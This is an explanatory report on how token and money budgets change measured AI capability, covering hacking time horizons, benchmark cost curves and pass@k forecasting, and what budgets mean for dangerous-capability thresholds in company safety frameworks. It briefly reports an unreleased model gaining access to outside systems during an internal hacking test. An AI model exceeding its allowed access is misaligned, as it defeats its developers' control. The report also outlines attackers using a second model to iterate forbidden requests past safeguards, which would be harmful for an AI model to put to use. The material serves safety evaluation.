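Errors by the automatic grader are a smaller concern. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and a grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers would reward a model for guessing repeatedly. McFadyen and colleagues used two stronger models to check a sample of GPT-4o-mini's grading. It had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected about 12% of the correct ones, so its mistakes probably lowered the scores.

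### Longer time horizons

AISI also uses its hacking challenges to estimate a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens per task. At that budget, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026.

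In July, AISI compared this budget with one of 50 million tokens. The larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the leading models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. AISI reported that the trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the small budget, it would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 6 and the second by about 17.

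The 14-hour estimate is shaky because the longest task in the set takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. In May, AISI said that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. It obtained the July figures with a statistical method that restrains extreme estimates, so the 14-hour estimate depends partly on that method.

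The 2-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with the fact that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. The estimate may come from the trend line fitted to several leading models. The results are good evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon considerably, but weaker evidence of how much.

Doubling the time a task takes people may also not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 of METR's software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily with length above that. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If hacking tasks are similar, the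 rise from 2 hours to 14 is a bigger advance than a sevenfold rise below 30 minutes would be.

### Why 20 times the tokens gave 7 times the horizon

Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon only 7-fold. This seems to conflict with another of AISI's July findings. For each of 78 hacking challenges and 211 METR software tasks, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model it came from. The number of tokens in these runs rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. At that rate, a 14-hour task should need only about seven times as many tokens as a 2-hour task.

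An 80% horizon, however, sets a much higher standard, because it requires one model to succeed four times out of five, whereas the successful run that uses the fewest tokens is the best of many attempts by many models. Suppose that run uses 1 million tokens on a 2-hour task and 7 million on a 14-hour task. A model might need a limit of 2.5 million tokens to succeed 80% of the time on the shorter task, because some attempts include false starts. It might need 50 million on the longer task, which has more steps at which something can go wrong. The required limit would then grow 20-fold, although the fewest tokens used in a successful run would grow only sevenfold.

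Redwood Research's February 2026 essay, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, makes a related distinction. A person paid by the hour costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long, which is not a diminishing return. The essay predicts that a model's compute use will also grow in proportion to task length at first. As tasks approach the limit of the model's ability, each further gain takes more and more compute. On AISI's figures, longer tasks could account for a factor of 7 in the budget, leaving a factor of about 2.9 for diminishing returns. METR (2026) likewise thinks that on most current tasks, returns to extra spending fall off sooner for AI agents than for people.

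The proportional relation is approximate. AISI describes it as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not say whether the exponent applies to tokens or to task length. If task length rises as tokens to the power of 0.7, then 20 times the tokens allows tasks about 8 times as long, close to the sevenfold increase in the horizon. If tokens rise as task length to the power of 0.7, the same increase should allow tasks about 70 times as long. AISI's examples fit the first reading better, because tokens grow faster than task length. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions.

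An independent study found a similar pattern at lower budgets. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete hacking tasks of about three hours half the time with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When the firm reran GPT-5.3 Codex with 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed, this time horizon rose about 3.4-fold, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. This probably overstates the effect of the larger budget, because the model got a second chance at the tasks it had failed and did not have to repeat its successes.

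A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

As the token budget grows, success on a single task rises more abruptly than the average over many tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs on the same task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so the chance of success climbs from low to high over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The average looks like a steady rise when a benchmark contains many tasks whose ranges start at different budgets.

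Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart with only 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation had used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A small test can therefore show that one model is better than another without showing whether the better model can carry out a particular attack.

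### Two studies where extra budget bought little

An international group of government testing bodies, including AISI, found almost no benefit from a larger budget. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed open models on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and the easier Intercode. The testers allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and then, in most cases, 5 million. They also calculated what the scores would have been with smaller limits. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

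Doubling the token limit made hardly any difference for one of the models on Cybench, even though it had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. The model often repeated itself, and in 29% of attempts on the challenges Seah and colleagues checked, it took exactly the same action at least three times in a row. The other model usually gave up long before the limit. A model that runs out of tokens may therefore be stuck, and the only way to find out is to test it with a higher limit.

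These results are consistent with AISI's later ones. AISI wrote about the exercise in July 2025, so the models were probably older than the ones that made good use of 50 million tokens. Both models also solved only about 10% of the Cybench challenges. The exercise supports AISI's view that the ability to use a large budget is fairly new.

The other study, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), tested more recent models. It compared hacking on Cybench with defensive work, in which a model searches security logs to reconstruct two past attacks. It limited the money spent on each task instead of the tokens. On the defensive questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.0% with a $2.10 limit and 73.9% with a $4.20 limit, a difference well within the margin of error.

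To see how much spending mattered for other models, they went back through the completed runs and counted only successes that had cost less than $0.80. The gains from allowing the full budget varied widely:

| Model | Gain on hacking (points) | Gain on defence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

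Kassianik and colleagues concluded that extra budget helps attackers more than defenders. The results for the first two models fit that conclusion, but those for the last two do not. However, GPT-5.5 had already solved 91.5% of the hacking challenges for less than $0.80, so it had little room to improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking runs were limited to $0.75, so a comparison above $0.80 could not have shown any gain.

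The defensive test had other limits. Whatever the budget, models could make only five web searches per question and send 250 messages per run, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the message limit in 14 of its 93 runs at the higher budget. Some of the answers were probably in the training data, since Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to the logs. The budgets were also small compared with the $10 that AISI spent on an average run. The study is fair evidence that a few extra dollars do not always help, but it doesn't show what $60 per question would achieve.

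The two studies and AISI's weak result on HealthBench suggest that extra tokens help when a model can tell whether it is making progress and is good enough to act on what it learns. A small coding experiment in *Interaction Scaling* illustrates the first condition. On 15 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 58% to 93% when its budget increased from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and it could run its code and respond to the results. When it sampled several answers without feedback, its score stayed at about 80%.

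### Newer models

No model in the June study is newer than April 2026, and developers have released several stronger ones since. In July, AISI mentioned that the latest models had scored even higher on hacking tasks when using more than 100 million tokens. By late October, AISI had not published a full repeat of the June comparison on its blog.

Later tests found that models given the same large budget still performed very differently. In July, AISI and the US government's testing centre gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for the open model GLM-5.2.

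But the gap closes with time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, found that the best open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Newer models may also need less budget for the same work. *OpenRUA* (2026), an October study in which models controlled robots, found that Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24% of the time and typically took 301 turns, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 75% of the time and typically took 73. Sonnet 5 was cheaper per token, but each success cost $93, compared with $11 for Fable 5.1. More turns helped every model up to a point, with diminishing returns. A limit of 100 turns would have cut short most of Sonnet 5's runs but left most of Fable 5.1's unaffected, so how much a fixed budget understates capability depends on the model as well as the task.

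## Mid-2026: reporting capability as a curve instead of a score

AI companies usually release a model with a table that gives a single score for each benchmark. In June 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that these tables were no longer a fair way to compare models, because a score now depends heavily on how long the model thinks. He wanted developers either to compare models at an equal budget of tokens, money or time, or to plot each model's score against the budget.

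Brown's example was OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. In the podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (No Priors, 2026), he recalled that people doubted the model for a few hours after its release because it beat GPT-5.4 by only a few percentage points on some benchmarks. But at their maximum settings, GPT-5.4 uses much more thinking time than GPT-5.5. With equal thinking time, he said, GPT-5.5 is substantially better.

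Brown gave no figures in the interview, and his employer benefits from a comparison that favours its newer model, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the older model scores 80% after 30 minutes and the newer one scores 82% after ten. A table of these scores shows a gap of two points. If the older model scores 70% when stopped after ten minutes, the gap at equal time is twelve points.

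Testers could instead let each model run until its score stops rising. Brown thinks this worked for GPT-3, which could do little with extra compute, but that current models with good supporting software can keep raising their scores for weeks on some benchmarks. Testers therefore have to choose a cutoff. Without a stated budget, a developer can also make a model look better by running it five times and having a judge pick the best answer. Brown would apply the same budget to products that divide tasks among several models.

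### Tokens, money or time

Token counts are easy to record and don't change with prices, but the amount of text and compute per token varies between models. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a model with 400 billion active parameters needs about ten times as much compute per token as one with 40 billion. Token counts also leave out other costs. When METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs.

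Measuring in money covers all of these costs, and money is usually what a customer or an attacker cares about. But prices include the seller's profit margin, so a developer can run its own model for less than its customers pay. Prices also fall, which makes an old curve out of date even though the model hasn't changed. If nobody sells the model, testers have to guess the price, as ARC Prize did when its estimates for o3 ranged from $3,000 to $30,000 per puzzle.

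Time matters to a user waiting for an answer or a company trying to stop an attack. It depends on the chips, how busy the servers are, and how much of the work can run in parallel. On ARC-AGI-1, o3's higher setting used 172 times as much compute as the lower one but took only about 11 times as long.

Redwood Research suggests another possible axis, the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task, to separate bigger jobs from diminishing returns. A model that costs $10 to run on a $100 job and $100 on a $1,000 job stays at 10%. This axis requires an estimate of the human cost of every task, which many benchmarks lack.

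The choice of axis can matter even when one model seems clearly better. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the layout of analog circuits, reports tokens, tool calls and time alongside scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. A chart with a token axis would show GPT-6 Astra ahead on both score and efficiency. But if GLM-5.3's tokens cost less than about a third as much, it is cheaper per task, and a chart with a money axis would show a trade-off. If developers publish the tokens, cost and time for every run, readers can draw the chart they need.

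### Turning a curve into a number

People will still want a single number to put in a table or a rule. Tom Cunningham surveyed the options in July 2026 for METR's *Notes*, a series of unpolished research updates. Some measures use only the model's curve, and others compare it with what people achieve for the same money.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Model D does well on small budgets but soon levels off, while Model E starts lower and keeps improving. The last row gives the scores of skilled people paid the same amount.

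| Spending per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 40 | 50 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Model E | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| People | 0 | 5 | 35 | 65 | 95 |

If scores follow straight lines between these points on a logarithmic axis, the measures give the following results:

| Measure | Model D | Model E | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $10 | 50 | 40 | D |
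| Score at $100 | 55 | 60 | E |
| Score at the plateau | 56 | at least 85 | E |
| Cost of scoring 50 | $10 | about $32 | D |
| Cost of scoring 60 | never reaches it | $100 | E |
| Points gained from $10 to $100 | 5 | 20 | E |
| Score adjusted for cost, at $1 per point | about 42 | about 30 | D |
| Score adjusted for cost, at $20 per point | about 51 | about 56 | E |
| What people need to match the model's $10 score | about $320 | about $150 | D |
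| Expenditure horizon | about $490 | about $4,000 | E |

The cost-adjusted score depends on how much a user values each point. At $20 per point, Model E does best by spending about $174, which gets it a score of about 64.8 points, worth $1,296. Subtracting the cost leaves about $1,122, the value of about 56 free points. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as people given the same amount of money.

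A safety tester would probably care most about Model E's score at $1,000 or more, while a company that answers millions of customer questions would choose Model D, so neither could rely on the measure the other prefers.

METR thinks a plain score is good enough when the curve is nearly flat and the budget is reasonable. A low fixed budget can also be useful when a larger one would hide the differences between models by letting them all solve almost everything. Measures based on a plateau don't work if the score never stops rising. Comparisons with people make results easier to apply to new tasks, but the expenditure horizon is undefined once a model does better than people at every budget.

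METR tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds to beat. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had expenditure horizons between zero and about $3,000. At METR's rounded figure of $2,500 per 1%, even the best agents fell behind people after improving the record by slightly more than 1%.

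METR also retested the agents' results because some of the apparent progress was random variation in training times. All the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, but those from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were real. For comparison, The Decoder reported that people had put about $250,000 of work into the contest. It also noted that METR had not tested the newer models available by then, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

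Even if an agent beats a person when each has $1,000, running it twice would not double the gain. According to METR, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and it finds them quickly and cheaply, so a second run has few left to find. METR thinks more efficient software would have lowered the agents' costs without making the final program much faster. METR's figure for human work is very uncertain, but errors in it should affect the ranking of the models less than their exact horizons.

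### Giving models adequate labour

*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, an essay by Joel Becker of METR and a co-author on Becker's blog, makes the broader claim that many scores are too low because testers do not allow models adequate labour. The essay defines this as letting a model use tokens until its score levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the task.

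Their main evidence comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. When METR tested models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores kept rising along a straight line as compute increased. The researchers had expected the gains to fade quickly because the models made so many obvious mistakes. The first results seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts per task, but this plateau disappeared as METR collected more data.

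Becker's straight line comes from repeated attempts, whereas a single long attempt usually leveled off. On most RE-Bench tasks the agent can see its current score, so a simple program can run many attempts and keep the best. The result therefore applies best to other tasks where progress is easy to measure. It is compatible with the earlier finding that people's scores on these tasks rose faster with extra time than the models' did.

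On three other benchmarks, Becker and his co-author expect similar gains but have not measured them:

- PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one chip to improve a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 models stopped after two to four hours on average, and longer runs tended to score higher.
- PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers. People scored about twice as high as the best agent, but had four times as long.
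- WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Each would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

The PostTrainBench example is the least convincing, because the agents stopped with most of their time unused. A longer limit would not help unless the software also kept them working. Better agents may also work for longer, in which case their higher scores come from their ability rather than the extra time.

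More thinking seems to raise scores on many benchmarks, but a tester can't assume that it will raise any particular score. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark in which agents forecast world events, ran GPT-5.5 at all five of the model's reasoning settings. Accuracy rose up to the "high" setting, but the highest setting brought no further gain.

### The cost of the right-hand end

Becker does not blame benchmark designers for using small budgets, because running many attempts at many tasks quickly becomes expensive. AISI paid about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. If costs grew in proportion to the limit, a run with a limit of 1 billion tokens would cost about $200, and five attempts at each of AISI's 71 short hacking challenges would cost about $71,000 for one model.

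Time and access also limit testing, and more money would not solve either problem. Some outside testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Even with unlimited access, a long serial run takes time.

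Measuring a whole curve need not take more compute than testing at the largest token limit alone. If testers run a model with a limit of 50 million tokens and record how many it has used when it solves each task, they can calculate its success rate at every smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way.

METR points out a weakness of this shortcut. A model that is told its budget may plan its work differently, as a person would with a day for a project instead of a week. If it would work faster under a small limit, a curve taken from long runs understates its low-budget score and exaggerates the gain from more compute. METR thinks testers should ideally tell models their budget and how their work will be scored, but does not know how much difference this makes, and it may be small for now. *BAGEN* (2026) tested how well five leading models could estimate the resources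 they still needed for a task, and found that they were too optimistic and slow to detect that they were going to fail.

Testers can also save money by avoiding unnecessary repeat runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that ends repeated testing once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The program requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success can be the most important result of a safety test. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It does not shorten individual runs, and a tester who planned only a few repeats would save less.

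### Forecasting from cheaper runs

If testers could predict scores at large token budgets from scores at small ones, they would need few long runs. Brown noted that AISI's scores rise fairly smoothly up to 100 million tokens, so testers could probably stop at a certain budget and extrapolate. He also said that little research had been done on this.

Researchers know more about predicting the effect of additional attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticised the usual method, which is to draw a straight line through the early results on logarithmic axes. The problems a model solves in its first few attempts can hide a group of much harder ones. For example, suppose that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is:

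- unsolved share = 0.9 / k + 0.1 / k^0.1

The formula gives 100% of problems unsolved at k = 1, the start of this scale, and about 17% at k = 10. A straight line through those two points on this scale predicts 0.5% unsolved at k = 1,000. The formula gives 5.1%, ten times as many, because its second term shrinks very slowly.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the model's chance of success varies across problems according to a beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers. They fit these numbers to the observed successes, then calculate the expected results for more attempts. They also devote more of the testing to the hardest problems, since these determine the results when the number of attempts is large. Their forecasts were much closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

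But any such forecast depends on an assumption the data may not be able to confirm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving one task and a 0.01% chance of solving another. Sixteen attempts at each will probably all fail, so the tasks will look equally hard. With 1,000 attempts at each, the model would almost certainly solve the first but have only about a 10% chance of solving the second.

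*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proved that adding more tasks generally can't fix this. If testers make 16 attempts per task, the success counts usually leave a range of possible results for any larger number of attempts, even with unlimited similar tasks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could have been between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%. Data from 10,000 attempts per problem put the share at about 3.1%.

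Singh and Singh also checked the beta method on easier, school-level mathematics problems. It predicted that about 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the better estimate was about 0.2%. One unusually hard problem accounted for most of the error. In their other three comparisons, the method predicted too many failures. They want researchers who publish such forecasts to include the full range that the data allow. For a safety test, the top of that range may be more useful than the central forecast.

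All this work assumes that attempts are independent, an assumption that fails for one long agent run in which the model learns from its mistakes. Forecasting a longer run is harder in some ways. AISI's example model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. With 800 million, it would reach about 52% if each doubling of tokens kept adding the same number of percentage points, but only about 41% if each doubling beyond 50 million added half as many, as Tillman's theory allows. Testers can check a forecasting method by applying it to the lower part of a curve they have already measured and seeing whether it predicts the rest.

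AISI says it is working on forecasts of this kind. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra compute stops increasing the range of tasks a model can solve. Testers could then use this budget for routine tests and avoid paying for tokens that don't change the result.

### Plateaus that the test creates

A forecast or a minimum budget will be wrong if the test itself caused the plateau. For example, raising the limit for a single run from 16,000 tokens to 10 million barely changed the score on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations in AISI's June study. A forecaster would have concluded that extra compute was useless. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%.

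The single runs had levelled off because the rule against repeated answers ended nearly all of them before they used up their tokens. Separate runs gave the model a fresh start. The 78% still overstates performance in ordinary use, because it counts the best of ten answers, and a patient or doctor would have to know which one that was. In a small pilot, a language model often chose the answer well enough to recover much of the difference on some benchmarks.

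Testers can check for this problem by recording why each run ended. If many failed runs used all their tokens, as about a third did on TerminalBench when the models received no feedback, a larger budget might help. If most ended because the model repeated itself or ran out of time, testers should change the software before concluding that the model can do no better.

Random variation can also look like a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues count growth as weak when the score rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, based on the last doubling of the budget. That threshold is a gain of about 0.3 points per doubling, which on a benchmark with 100 tasks and five attempts at each is one or two successful attempts. Chance could easily decide whether the curve appears to have levelled off.

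### The case for a single score

Fixed-budget scores are affordable to produce, and everyone who uses the same limit can compare results. They may also be closer to normal use. Brown himself said that letting a model think for a week is not very practical, because people work better when they can exchange quick replies with it and correct it along the way. A company choosing a model for customer service has little reason to pay for a test with 100 million tokens.

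These are good reasons to publish a score at a normal budget, but not to publish only that score. When two models' curves cross, as those of Models D and E do, which one ranks higher depends on the budget. Typical use is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The cost objection is strongest for very large budgets, but it is weaker when testers have already run the model for millions of tokens, because their records contain the results for every smaller budget.

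McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets, with the same rules for feedback and repeated attempts. They also want to keep the low end of the curve, because it shows what people with little money could do.

### Who publishes curves

AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports how many tasks they can solve at each, and how reliably. METR published spending curves for its NanoGPT agents, and notes that OpenAI has shown how the chance of solving the Erdős unit-distance problem, a famous question in geometry, changes with inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's safety report on its model Muse Spark as evidence that more inference can improve hacking results.

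Other companies give a score and its cost without a full curve. According to The Decoder, Anthropic promoted Claude Opus 5 by saying it doubled Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark at a lower cost per task. Reporting the cost is more informative than giving a score alone, but it doesn't show what the model could do with ten times the money.

In March, AISI found that only some organisations reported their limits on tokens, steps, time and cost. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed building performance curves into benchmarks. A developer that publishes only one score could still state the token limit and the share of failed runs that reached it, which would at least warn readers when the score is probably too low.

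## Late 2026: when does a model count as dangerous?

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a developer's duties should be "proportionate to capabilities and risks". Such rules could cover models that legal compute thresholds miss, but regulators would have to decide when a model counts as having a capability, which on many tasks depends on the inference budget.

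### What a capability claim has to specify

The claim "this model can break into a company's network" could mean that the model succeeds every time for a few cents, or that it succeeded once in a hundred attempts of 50 million tokens each. To make the claim precise, a tester has to give the budget, the success rate and the test conditions.

AISI's example model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose these are its chances on a single task. An attacker with 50 million tokens could make 25 short attempts instead of one long one, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. But 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never the others. Repeating the attempts would then add nothing, so testers need to report results for each task as well as the average.

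The relevant success rate also depends on the consequences of failure. Someone searching for flaws in downloaded software can fail thousands of times unnoticed, while an intruder on a defended network may get only one attempt.

The test conditions include the model's tools, any hints it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. Tests without safeguards measure the model's underlying ability, and tests of the finished product measure what an ordinary user can get from it. For an open model, tests without safeguards matter more, because anyone who has the parameters can train the safeguards away.

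A more useful claim would be that a model took over a test network in three of ten attempts, with $500 per attempt, standard hacking tools and no defenders. Even this leaves a lot of uncertainty, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Ordinary users, attackers and the plateau

Noam Brown said on the No Priors podcast that a model can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, and more still with $10 million. He asked which budget a safety test should use. A model could count as dangerous if it reaches a set success rate at an ordinary user's budget, at a realistic attacker's budget, or at the plateau, where more compute no longer helps.

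The table gives invented success rates for three models on a serious hacking task. In this example, a 50% success rate counts as dangerous, an attacker has $10,000 to spend, and all three models' success rates have levelled off by $10 million of spending.

| Budget for the attack | $10 | $10,000 | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Model G | 5% | 70% | 85% |
| Model H | 0% | 8% | 55% |

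Only Model F is dangerous at an ordinary user's budget. Defining danger by that budget suits crimes such as small-scale fraud, where the offender earns little from each victim and won't spend much. It misses Model G, which a criminal gang could use to break into a hospital's computer systems and demand a ransom. If the gang expects $1 million from a successful attack, spending $10,000 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

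Models F and G are both dangerous at the attacker's budget, but it is difficult to decide which attacker to assume. A government agency might spend $10 million and get good results from Model H, while a teenager might have $100. The budget also has to suit the type of harm. For a biological weapon, laboratory work may cost far more than tokens, so testers would have to make assumptions about an attacker's skills and equipment too.

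All three models count as dangerous if we measure them at the plateau. This definition requires no guess about attackers and does not change with prices, but it includes Model H even though somebody with $10 million could hire skilled hackers instead. It can also include almost any model if the attacker can check the results, because even a tiny chance of success per attempt becomes a near-certainty over enough attempts. A model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would need about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding. At $500 each, those attempts would cost nearly $350 million.

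Testing at the attacker's budget is the best basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs now, because it measures harm that somebody could plausibly cause. Testers can improve the test by comparing the result with what the same money would buy without the model. If $10,000 spent on freelance hackers gave a 20% chance of success, Model H's 8% would add little. The comparison is imperfect, since a freelancer may refuse the job or go to the police. Results at larger budgets are still useful as a warning of what may soon become affordable.

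### What the frameworks say about budgets

AI companies set their capability thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks. In the June interview, Brown said that companies gave little attention to inference compute in most of these frameworks, though some frameworks covered it better than others. He explained that companies had developed many of them around the time of ChatGPT, when a larger inference budget made little difference.

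The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It calls "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That is a good reason to test again with more compute, but the statement does not specify how much. OpenAI planned to combine frequent automated tests with less frequent, more rigorous investigations, but the framework does not detail the tests.

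Some thresholds imply a budget without stating one, so whether a model crosses them depends partly on what it costs to run. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong engineer as an assistant. OpenAI could afford to give every researcher a model that did this work for $10 an hour, but not one that cost $10,000 an hour.

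OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It says that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds", so OpenAI can apply its own safeguards to a model that no law covers. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during an internal hacking test.

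Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to setting an explicit budget by limiting the cost of further work to 1% of the training cost, or $700,000 for a $70 million training run. This limit is easy to calculate, but it has little to do with what an attacker can afford. A cheaper training run would also lower the limit, even though the model might be just as dangerous.

Anthropic substantially changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a main section on Risk Reports, with rules for their timing and outside review, and the old safety levels are now in an appendix. A Risk Report would be a natural place for Anthropic to state the largest inference budget it had tested, and outside reviewers could then question whether that budget was large enough.

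Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, uses early-warning tests with an alert level low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching a dangerous level between two rounds of testing. The gap between the two levels has to allow for larger inference budgets as well as better training, because users can raise their budgets at any time.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to the attacker's-budget definition. Under the Code, developers should avoid underestimating their models' capabilities, and inference compute is listed as something testers can adjust. For deliberate misuse, testers should match what the relevant attackers could realistically get out of the model. The Code also lists inference compute as a possible trigger for extra, lighter tests. It sets no token or dollar amount, so two developers could both follow it and use very different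 budgets.

### Testing for budgets nobody has run

In his July talk at ICML, Brown recommended updating these frameworks "to account for realistic high-compute use". The word "realistic" matters because it rules out testing with unlimited money. In the interview, Brown declined to say whether a company should still release a model that becomes dangerous only with a large budget.

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Tommaso Cerruti of ETH Zürich argues that testers should estimate results at budgets larger than they can afford. Cerruti proposes assessing risk separately for different levels of attacker effort and labelling each safety claim with the conditions under which it holds. For example, a developer might report that a model failed a hacking test in every attempt at $100 and succeeded in 10% of attempts at $10,000, then forecast that it would probably succeed in 20 to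 40% at $1 million.

Cerruti applies the same reasoning to safeguards. An attacker can use a second model to write many versions of a forbidden request, see which ones come closest to working, and spend more compute on those. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of such requests and each outcome is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from the failures could do better, although a company that notices the pattern may close the account first. The safeguard's failure rate on a fixed list of prompts would not account for the attacker's learning or the company's response.

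One objection is that large budgets would make thresholds too easy to cross. If the budget has no upper limit, even a model with a small chance of success on each attempt would probably succeed eventually. Almost every model that can write code would then need the strictest safeguards, and the threshold would no longer help a company decide where to concentrate them. Users, including security teams that use AI to find flaws in their own systems, would lose access to models that pose little real danger.

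This is a good argument against using the plateau as the threshold, but not against testing at a realistic attacker's budget. A company can also adjust its response to how much an attacker would have to spend. It could monitor accounts that spend unusually large amounts on hacking tasks if a model is dangerous only at $10,000, and apply stricter limits to everyone if the model is dangerous at $10. This would not work for an open model, because the developer cannot see who runs it.

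Projections can be badly wrong, as the errors in predicting pass@k showed, and a company could choose the forecasting method that gives the most convenient answer. A simple safeguard is to require at least one real test at a budget some way above the one used for the forecast. If the forecast gets that result wrong, testers should not rely on it for budgets a hundred times larger.

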